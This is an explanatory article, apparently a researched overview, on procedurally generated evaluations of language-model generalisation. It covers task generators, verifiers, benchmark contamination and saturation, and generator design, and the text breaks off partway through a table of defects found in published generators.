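# Procedurally generated evaluations of how language-model capabilities generalise across domains

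## What is a procedurally generated evaluation, and what does it test?

A procedurally generated evaluation is a test in which a computer program generates the problems. The program can produce as many problems as researchers want, vary them in ways they control, and work out the correct answers. Researchers today mainly use these tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. They want to find out whether a model that solves some problems of a kind has a skill that extends to others, which machine-learning researchers call generalisation. A correct answer alone does not show this, because the model's training data may have included the same problem.

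The usual alternative is a fixed benchmark, a list of questions that people write once and reuse for every model. Fixed lists suffer from contamination, meaning that the questions, their answers or close variants of them end up in training data. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) say that procedural generation gained ground because of this problem. They say it works best on tasks formal enough that a program can draw questions at random from a very large space and compute or check the answers. Problems in mathematics and logic are formal enough for this, unlike judging the quality of a eulogy.

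### A cooking problem and its generator

*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-4 and other models on asynchronous planning problems, in which some steps wait for others while some run in parallel. As a simplified example, suppose a cook must complete step A, which takes 10 minutes, step B, which takes 20, and step C, which takes 15. C can't start until A is finished, but any number of steps can otherwise run at once. The problem is to find how soon the meal can be ready. A and C together take 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and B runs alongside them for 20, so the shortest possible time is max(10 + 15, 20) = 25 minutes.

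A generator is a program that produces such problems together with their correct answers, or with a way to check an answer. It can randomly fill in a template, which is a problem text with slots for the names, the times and the condition about order. Each filled-in problem is an instance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so anyone who runs the same generator with the same seed gets the same instance. A task family is the set of all instances that one generator or template can produce. Families vary widely in size, and the cooking template yields 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 instances if the times are whole minutes from 1 to 60 and everything else is held constant. A domain is a field or kind of reasoning, such as algebra, graph problems, planning or chemistry, that contains many task families.

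The last part is the verifier, the code that decides whether a model's answer is correct. For the cooking problem, it only has to compare a number with 25. Some verifiers don't need a stored answer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sudoku verifier that checks a completed grid against the rules, because a puzzle may have many valid solutions. The paper writes the three parts as a triple, E = (I, P, R), where I is the template, P is the program that draws the random choices and R is the verifier. At difficulty level d, P_d draws a set of parameters p, which for the cooking problem would hold the number of steps, their times and the conditions about order. Filling the template with p gives the instance I_p, and R_p scores the answer.

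The level d is a difficulty parameter, a setting that controls how hard the instances are. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators with verifiers. It distinguishes difficulty parameters from structural ones, which change a problem's basic properties, and stylistic ones, which change names, number formats or framing and should not affect difficulty.

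### Five changes to the problem

If a model answers "25", that answer alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned, recalled a memorised answer, or added the two numbers that the text connects. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers vary the problem and measure how the score changes.

The mildest change is to give the problem new names and numbers. Cooking becomes decorating, and the times become 10, 40 and 15. B now takes longer than A and C together, so the answer is 40. A model that had only learned to add the two connected steps would still answer 25. Such a rule is a shortcut, a regularity in the test that gives the right answer without the skill the test should measure. New numbers do not always expose a shortcut. B takes longer than A and C together in only 34,220 of the 216,000 instances above, so a model that always adds A and C would score 84%. How much a high score on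 new names and numbers shows therefore depends on how the generator draws the numbers.

Next, we can make the problem larger by adding a step D of 5 minutes that waits for both B and C, and a step E of 12 minutes that waits for B alone. The chains are now A–C–D (30 minutes), B–D (25) and B–E (32), so the answer is 32. This requires no new kind of reasoning, but a model may have learned a method that works only for three steps, comparing the one pair of linked steps with the step left over. Even with the right method, it has more partial results to keep track of, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

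A problem can also require a second skill. Suppose B and C, from the original three steps, have to share the only oven. If B goes in first, C follows at minute 20 and the meal is ready at minute 35. If C goes in first, it has to wait for A and comes out at minute 25, and B finishes at minute 45. The answer is therefore 35, but a model that only finds the longest chain will still answer 25. In *OMEGA*, a set of 40 generators for mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) aim to combine skills so that they interact in this way, rather than setting two exercises in sequence. In one of their examples, a model practises finding common factors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials, and is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

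The same dependencies can also appear as a graph or as code. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions for planning problems like the cook's. In the graph version, one table lists which steps follow which, another lists the durations, and the model has to find the length of the longest path. In the code version, the model sees a Python function that searches for the longest path, along with an input, and has to give the output. The answer to the cook's problem is 25 in every version. Problems like these are isomorphic tasks, meaning that the same procedure solves them even though the words, notation or field differ. A model that can solve one version may not be able to solve another, because a story requires it to work out the dependencies from sentences, while the graph version lists them. Lin and colleagues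 found that training on graphs or code did not reliably generalise to problems in ordinary language.

The largest change is to a different field. Sometimes the new task still uses the same procedure. To name a branched hydrocarbon, a chemist looks for the longest continuous chain of carbon atoms, which is again a search for a longest path, but only someone who can read a structural formula will recognise it. A Sudoku shares no procedure with the cooking problem, though solving both may involve some general habits, such as keeping track of constraints. Good results in both fields would be stronger evidence of a broad ability than good results in one. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to do the reasoning but not know the chemistry. When training on one task family or domain changes performance on another, the change is called transfer.

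These five changes are not strictly ordered by difficulty, since a model could trace fifty steps in code but fail on three in a story. Sun and colleagues also test a change not covered by these five, which they call transformative generalisation, where the practised method becomes unworkable and the solver needs a different one. For example, suppose there are twenty rounds of three cooking steps each, and every step must wait for the whole previous round to finish. Listing all the chains means going through 3^20 of them, about 3.5 billion, whereas adding up the slowest step of each round gives the answer directly.

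### Where these tests sit in generalisation research

Researchers had studied generalisation in language processing under many names before *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers under one scheme, the GenBench taxonomy. The taxonomy has five axes: the motivation of a study, the type of generalisation, the type of shift (how the test data differ from the training data), the source of that shift, and its locus (the stages of training and testing between which it occurs). The six types of generalisation are compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-language, cross-domain and robustness.

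In the taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues, new names and numbers belong under robustness. The oven problem is compositional, because it recombines familiar elements to handle new inputs. Adding steps also fits that definition, since the taxonomy has no separate type for length. Moving to another field is generalisation across tasks. Graphs and code fit the taxonomy least well. Robustness seems the closest type, because the task stays the same and only its presentation changes. One could also argue for "domain", but the taxonomy uses that word for a body of texts with its own topics or style, such as letters or telephone calls, and not for a kind of reasoning.

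The axes about shift matter more for interpreting a score than the type of generalisation does. Researchers who train a network from scratch on generated problems and test it on others they held back control both the training and test data, so they can state exactly what is new. In the simplest case, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the rule that connects inputs to answers, p(y|x), stays the same. With a commercial language model, researchers control only the test data. The training data are usually secret, so they have to assume that the test data differ from them, which Hupkes and colleagues call an "assumed shift". A fresh seed makes it very likely that the exact instance is new, at least in a large family, but the model may still have trained on thousands of instances from the same generator.

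### Generated tests from 2015 to 2019

Most early generated tests had a cleaner design than later ones. Their results show how much performance can differ between kinds of generalisation, but they are no guide to what current models can do, because the networks tested were small by present standards and learned the task from the generated examples.

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, simulated a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. Their program, bAbI, turned the events into sentences and took the answers from the state of the simulation. For example, a question might ask where the football is after John picks it up in the playground. Each of the twenty tasks tested one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a route, and the pass mark was 95% after 1,000 training questions. The best network averaged 93%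 but failed four tasks, scoring 36% on finding routes, even though its training included hints about which sentences mattered. Weston and colleagues thought that failing a task predicts failure on real problems that need the same reasoning, but that a system that passes all twenty is not necessarily close to full reasoning.

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced, turned attention to combination. A small grammar produces 20,910 commands, and the network translates each into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The results depended almost entirely on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and test:

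| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone and on combinations of other commands | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone and on combinations of other commands | 1.2% |

The contrast between the last two rows probably arises because turning left also appears in many other training commands, such as "walk left", while jumping appears only in the command "jump". Researchers disagreed about what the failure means. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula and colleagues criticised the first findings in a follow-up and designed new divisions that rearrange only familiar words, as in "jump around right", but again concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.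 A later reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) applied the method to school mathematics, with two million training questions for each question type. Interpolation tests used the same question types as training. Extrapolation tests went beyond the training questions by using larger numbers, more terms or more chained operations. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, averaged 0.76 on interpolation and 0.50 on extrapolation. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so the gap is only a rough measure.

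The Transformer scored 90% or more on questions that mixed addition and subtraction, and on those that mixed multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that combined all four operations with brackets. It could add long lists of varied numbers, yet it gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. It got 14 of 40 questions right from real exams for British 16-year-olds. Sun and colleagues now describe the dataset as elementary and tailored to earlier models.

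Video games let researchers measure how much variety a learner needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin and each seed fixes one level. They trained agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, on a limited number of levels and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. After training on 100 levels, an agent with a small network succeeded on 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones, a sign of overfitting, or learning the training material too closely. After training on 16,000 levels, it succeeded on 89% of those levels and 88% of new ones. An agent with a larger network needed fewer levels, succeeding on 96% of new ones after training on 4,000.

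In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as an older benchmark of Atari games does. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

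In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen and colleagues found that agents trained on generated levels stopped overfitting to particular levels but could still overfit to the distribution that the generator produced. How well the agents played levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator produced their training levels.

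## What do fixed benchmarks miss?

A score on a fixed benchmark can mislead in three ways. If questions have leaked into a model's training data, the score may partly measure memory. The test may also be saturated, meaning that the best models all score about the same. Finally, the score is an average over questions that differ in many respects at once, so it can't show whether a model fails because a problem is longer, has unfamiliar wording or combines two skills. Most of the research concerns leakage. There is strong evidence that leakage is common, but how much it raises scores varies a great deal between models and tests.

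### Finding leaked questions

The direct way to check whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for them. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences that also appeared in a test, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Outsiders can rarely search the training data of commercial models, and these searches miss reworded questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these filters miss. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text, the general text a model learns from first, and all the data from later training stages. They found at least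 one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test of competition programming. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and about as much on the other half. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, which they take as evidence that the gains do not extend beyond the benchmark. This conclusion is less secure, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories when guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

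An older result, from *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024), points the same way. When the small model GPT-2 Large was given extra training on summarisation, other examples of the same kind mostly helped it about as much as the test examples themselves. If practice on a type of question helps nearly as much as seeing the questions, deleting every copy of a test from the training data would not make the test clean.

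Researchers without access to the training data can look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and let them continue. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of another test, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

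Leading commercial models have shown similar signs. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much their scores depended on it.

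### What leaked questions do to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by deliberately putting a test into training data. They used MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 was drawn. Its test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Extra copies replaced web text, so models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text.

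Up to 10 copies of the test in the training data made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried two variants of the problems, one with the text reworded and the other with only the numbers changed. Scores on both fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than those of models that had not been trained on the test. The models had memorised text without learning any method that worked on a close variant.

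This experiment put a large amount of leaked test data into training. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred copies therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's. The models were also too small to solve competition problems without the leak. A bigger model might learn something general from leaked solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how leakage and real ability interact at that scale.

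A more sensitive measure picks up even one copy. Cross-entropy loss measures how improbable a model finds the reference solutions, so lower is better. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computation spent on training. The last term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Without leakage, E was 3.594. Almost all the models that had seen even a single copy got below that figure. Taken literally, one leaked copy was worth more than an infinite amount of training on clean text. I would not take it quite literally, since the curve comes from five small model sizes, but it does show that leakage can change a model well before the score moves.

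Memorised solutions were also fragile. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved for models with little or no contamination but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A model reproducing a memorised solution has to get every token right, so one random error can make the rest of the solution wrong, and scores fell most on long solutions.

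Leakage can also mislead researchers about a training method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the correct ones. Several studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out memorised answers. To test this, they wrote RandomCalculation, a generator that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. On these new problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

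The proposed explanation for gains from random rewards depends on the training algorithm, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved about 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 soon reaches the limits of 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen outputs the model already gave a high probability, including memorised answers. However, much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

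The evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen2.5's training data is strong. Leakage plausibly explains the gains from random rewards, but this is less certain because RandomCalculation's problems are different in kind from MATH-500's, as well as new. They involve only arithmetic, and many of the answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to reward answers that were close. New problems of the same kind as MATH-500's would have made a cleaner comparison.

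### Comparing a test with its neighbours

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made that kind of comparison for GSM8K, a popular 2021 benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They had people write a closely matched benchmark, GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems and no help from language models. When annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new test was probably no harder.

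Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorising the exact questions seems to explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen between model versions by their scores on it.

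A close twin is hard to make, and a slightly harder one would make every model look contaminated. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, get around this by using other models to correct for difficulty. Their method finds a model's rank among a set of reference models on a comparison test, then looks up the score that goes with the same rank on the original benchmark. If S_D(M) is model M's score on the benchmark, S_ref(M) its score on the comparison test and H the function that converts one to the other, the inflation is

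δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)).

In one worked example, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which corresponds to 37% on the original test. It scores 72% on the original, so its score there is 35 points too high.

The meaning of a score gap depends on the comparison test. If a model does worse on reworded versions of the same questions, it has probably memorised the text. If it does as well on reworded versions but worse on new questions in the same style, it has learned those particular problems. A gap between two different benchmarks for the same skill is the weakest evidence, since the benchmarks may differ for reasons other than contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues tested their method, ConStat, on models they deliberately trained on test material. Using new questions in the same style, it detected 98% of the contaminated models, compared with 71% for the best rival method. They also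 found inflated scores in well-known models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. However, ConStat only compares models with each other, so it would miss contamination that helped all of them equally.

The same approach works for a single famous prompt. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for "an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (an SVG is a picture written as code). The prompt became so well known that people began to suspect AI companies of training on it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) paired 8 animals, including the pelican, with 6 vehicles, including the bicycle, and asked seven models to draw each of the 48 combinations three times. Another language model scored the 1,008 pictures. Pelicans ranked sixth among the animals, bicycles ranked fifth among the vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd among the combinations.

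A pelican on a bicycle may just be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated each lab's advantage over the average lab on that prompt, after adjusting for each combination's difficulty. No lab had a statistically significant advantage. The largest was 0.35 points on a five-point scale, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than average on bicycles in general (p = 0.022), but about one of 21 such estimates should look significant by chance. Castillo found no sign that labs train on the prompt. With three pictures per model and combination, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It could also have missed an equal effect at every lab, because it compared each lab with the average.

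### Saturation and the single average

A test can stop being useful even if it never leaked. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. It defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated statistical error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error.

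The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on how the error is estimated. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the usual error formula gives a saturation index of about 0.09, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate, and this gives 0.93, which is very high. They report that switching methods hardly changes the order of the benchmarks but leaves only 18% of them in the same category. The figure of 29 is therefore better read as a sign that saturation is widespread than as an exact count.

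Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, but it can also come from errors in the test. After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct fixes. The best models may therefore have been closer to the highest score achievable with correct fixes than 80.9% suggests.

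Procedural generation does not prevent saturation by itself. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, the 14 benchmarks that used templates were not significantly less saturated than the other 46. But a generator with a difficulty parameter lets researchers produce harder instances when models start to score near 100%, and it can supply enough of them to detect small differences.

A single average can hide differences between models. Suppose a test has 100 planning problems like the cook's, half with three steps and half with ten. One model solves 90% of the short problems and 30% of the long ones, while another solves 60% of each. Both score 60%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups of questions, which would distinguish these two models. Subgroup results still wouldn't prove that length causes the first model's failures, because long problems that people write may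 also have larger numbers or more complicated sentences. To find the cause, researchers need problems that differ in only one respect. Castillo could separate the effect of the pelican from that of the bicycle because every animal appeared with every vehicle, and few written benchmarks have that structure.

### Can rankings survive?

Some defenders of benchmarks accept most of these criticisms. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that the main product of benchmarks has always been the ranking of models, not the scores, and that the ranking holds up surprisingly well when researchers change the test.

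The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s (Koyejo, *Compass and certificate*). Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. According to Hardt, researchers later retrained the main model designs of that period on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to be as different from ImageNet as possible, and got the same ranking.

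Hardt does not think this stability carries over automatically to language models. Each developer trains on different data, so one model may have been trained much more for a test than another. The GSM1k results show how this could change rankings. A model that scored 85% on the old test and lost 8 points on the new one would fall behind a model that scored 80% on both. Hardt also notes that in some popular collections of tests that average over many tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

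His remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same training on the task before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this idea. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, but the rankings agreed much more closely after each model had practised. The test then measures how well a model performs after preparation rather than as released.

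Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass because it can point developers in the right direction without establishing that a model is fit for use. Similarly, a benchmark could rank models perfectly even if none of them could generalise to a fourth cooking step.

### Secret, dated, new and generated questions

Generating questions procedurally is one way to replace a leaked test. The main alternatives are keeping the questions secret, continually adding recent ones, as LiveBench does, or having people write a new set.

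| Remedy | Cost | Openness | Control over what varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | People still have to write and guard them | Outsiders can't inspect them | No more than in a public test |
| Dated questions | Someone has to keep collecting them | Public once released | Little, and difficulty may drift between releases |
| New human-written twin | High for every new set | Public or secret, but a public set can leak | A rough match on a few measures |
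| Generated questions | Programming at the start, then very little per question | The code can be public | Exact, but only for what the generator covers |

GSM1k illustrates how much work it takes to write new questions. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems, and a second group solved them independently. 1,205 problems were left after that check, a quality audit and a final step to match the size of the answers to GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems secret, but had to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. They held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked, and promised to publish everything by June 2025. Secrecy doesn't obviously prevent saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they had only four private ones.

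Comparing problems published before and after a model was trained is an easy way to check for memorisation. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems word for word and none of the 2025 problems. New problems prevent memorisation only temporarily, because later models can train on them too.

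Researchers can publish a generator's code and still test each model on fresh instances, though the model may have been trained on other instances from the same generator. They can also change one feature of a problem and hold the rest constant, as GSM-Symbolic does by turning GSM8K problems into templates. The drawback is limited coverage. Zhang and colleagues objected that programs that vary the numbers in existing problems cover only "a tiny portion of the full problem space", while their annotators could invent new situations.

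## How is a task generator built?

Most generators sample a hidden structure, fill in its values, compute the answer, discard unsuitable problems and write the rest as text. A verifier then checks the model's replies. The cooking problem, in which A takes 10 minutes, B takes 20, and C takes 15 and can't start until A is finished, is simple enough to illustrate every step.

### From a dependency graph to a question

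The hidden structure here is a dependency graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow from A to C means that C cannot start until A is finished. A simple way to sample such a graph is to put the steps in a fixed order and then, for each pair, add an arrow from the earlier step to the later one with probability p. Every arrow points forward, so no step can depend on itself, even indirectly.

The generator then draws a duration d(v) for each step v and works out the earliest time f(v) at which the step can finish:

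f(v) = d(v) + max f(u),

where the maximum runs over all the steps u that v waits for, and counts as 0 if there are none. The answer is the largest f(v). In the example, f(A) = 10, f(B) = 20 and f(C) = 15 + 10 = 25, so the answer is 25. In pseudocode:

```
generate(seed, n, p, max_time, style):
    start the random numbers from seed
    repeat
        for each pair of steps i < j:
            with probability p, let j wait for i
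        for each step j, in order:
            time[j] = random whole number from 1 to max_time
            finish[j] = time[j] + largest finish[i] that j waits for, or 0
        answer = largest finish[j]
    until the instance passes every check
    text = write the arrows and times as a story in this style
    return text, answer

verify(reply, answer):
    return (last number in reply) == answer
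```

Even this short verifier would wrongly reject the reply "25 minutes, because B only takes 20". Many generators therefore specify the exact answer format in the prompt.

The text has to state every assumption the solver makes. If it doesn't say that any number of steps can run at once, a reader may assume that the cook does one thing at a time and answer 45. Published generators contain similar slips. In a Reasoning Gym example printed by Stojanovski and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to give the shortest path through a grid as a list of directions, then asks for the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", so a model that took the last sentence literally and answered "3" would not match it.

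The way a generator samples its graphs also affects how many steps can run in parallel. *A Comparison of Random Task Graph Generation Methods for Scheduling Problems* (Canon, El Sayah and Héam, 2019) studied graphs of computing tasks that wait for one another like steps in a recipe. With 30 tasks and p = 0.5, the largest group of tasks that could run at the same time had 3.6 members on average. A 30-step recipe sampled this way would be almost sequential. It would also have about 218 arrows, most of them redundant (if B waits for A and C waits for B, C already has to wait for A). Sampling uniformly from all possible graphs made the largest group slightly smaller, at 3.1. The usual alternative is to choose a number of layers, distribute the steps among them and add arrows only between layers, which gives much more control over how many steps can run in parallel.

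### Difficulty, structure and style

The cook's generator could have all three kinds of setting used in Reasoning Gym. The number of steps n would be a difficulty parameter, like the degree of a polynomial in an algebra problem. A rule that two steps share an oven would be a structural parameter, like the depth of a proof in a logic problem. A switch from cooking to decorating would be stylistic.

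The durations are harder to classify. Changing them from 10, 20 and 15 minutes to 12, 31 and 15 leaves the steps, the arrow and the number of digits the same, but it breaks the shortcut of adding the two linked steps. A and C now take 27 minutes together while B takes 31, so B alone determines the answer. If researchers treat durations as style and the score drops, they may wrongly conclude that unfamiliar numbers confuse the model.

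Difficulty parameters have a similar problem, because the same setting can produce both easy and hard instances. Reasoning Gym's default setting for prime factorisation draws numbers from 2 to 1,000. One of its sample instances is 656, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41 and is quick to factorise by trial division. The same setting can produce 997, which is prime, so trial division has to rule out every prime up to 31. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, has fifteen levels that increase in structural richness but are not calibrated for difficulty. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 39 types of combinatorial problem, records how long an exact solver needed for each instance. This measures difficulty separately from the settings, though a problem that is slow for a solver may not be hard for a language model.

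Sun and colleagues have a notation for OMEGA that keeps settings and difficulty apart. A template τ has a vector of parameters θ, which comes from a set Θ_τ of allowed values. Each choice of θ gives an instance x_{τ,θ}, and the task family is

P_τ = { x_{τ,θ} | θ ∈ Θ_τ }.

A complexity measure δ then assigns a positive whole number to each θ. This number is the matrix size in problems about matrix rank, the number of operations in mixed arithmetic and the number of corners in problems about rotating a polygon. To test whether a skill extends to harder problems, Sun and colleagues train a model on instances with δ(θ) ≤ δ₀ and test it on instances with δ(θ) > δ₀.

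For the cook's generator, θ would contain the number of steps, the arrows and the durations, and the natural choice for δ is the number of steps. Both sets of durations above then have δ = 3, even though a different chain decides the answer in each. Sun and colleagues chose parameters that vary the solution path in this way, because new numbers that leave the path unchanged add little challenge. A test of whether new names and numbers matter, however, has to keep the deciding chain fixed. One generator can serve both purposes if it records the deciding chain with each instance. Reasoning Gym already stores metadata such as the prime factors of a number or the layout of a grid.

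### Getting the answer right

A generator can guarantee a correct answer by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes a generator of algebra problems that draws the solutions first and then builds an equation around them. It then uses the algebra program SymPy to check that the finished problem simplifies to the intended solutions. The cook's problem can be built the same way. The generator could choose the answer 25, split it into 10 for A and 15 for C, and give B any duration up to 25. Problems built this way are correct by construction, as long as no later step in the program introduces an error.

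The pseudocode above works forwards instead, sampling a problem and then solving it, so it needs a solver that is exact and fast enough. The short formula for f(v) solves the basic cooking problem, but it fails if several steps share one oven, because the answer then depends on the order of the steps. Ten such steps can go in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, so a simple search soon becomes slow. Sun and colleagues describe OMEGA as correct by construction, but many of its answers come from solvers, including exhaustive enumeration for counting problems, a grid search to find where two curves cross, and computer vision to count the polygons in a drawing. Enumeration is exact, but a grid search can miss two crossings that lie very close together unless the grid is fine enough.

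Some questions have many right answers. If the model has to give a schedule for the meal, B can start at any time in the first five minutes. The verifier can simulate the schedule and confirm that C starts after A has finished and that everything is ready by minute 25. It still needs a solver to establish that 25 minutes is the shortest possible time, since a schedule can obey all the rules and take longer. Pati and colleagues check a proposed solution by adding it to the original constraints and running the solver again, so any valid solution counts. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of 44 algorithmic tasks, lists every solution in advance for problems that have more than one, and accepts any of them. Listing works for small puzzles but becomes impractical when the number of solutions grows very large.

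None of these methods helps if the text, the stored answer and the verifier don't describe the same problem. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, looked for such mismatches in two popular collections, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. Language models read the source code, and a small model attempted easy sample problems. Whenever it failed to get full marks, a stronger model and then a person examined the case. They reproduced each confirmed fault by hand. They found serious defects in the default settings of 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. The defects occur at every stage of the pipeline:

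| Stage | Task | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling values | Futoshiki, a number grid with "greater than" signs (SynLogic) | The signs are random, so each has an even chance of contradicting the stored solution |
| Computing the answer | Syllogisms (Reasoning Gym) | The solver omits one rule of logic and labels some invalid arguments valid |
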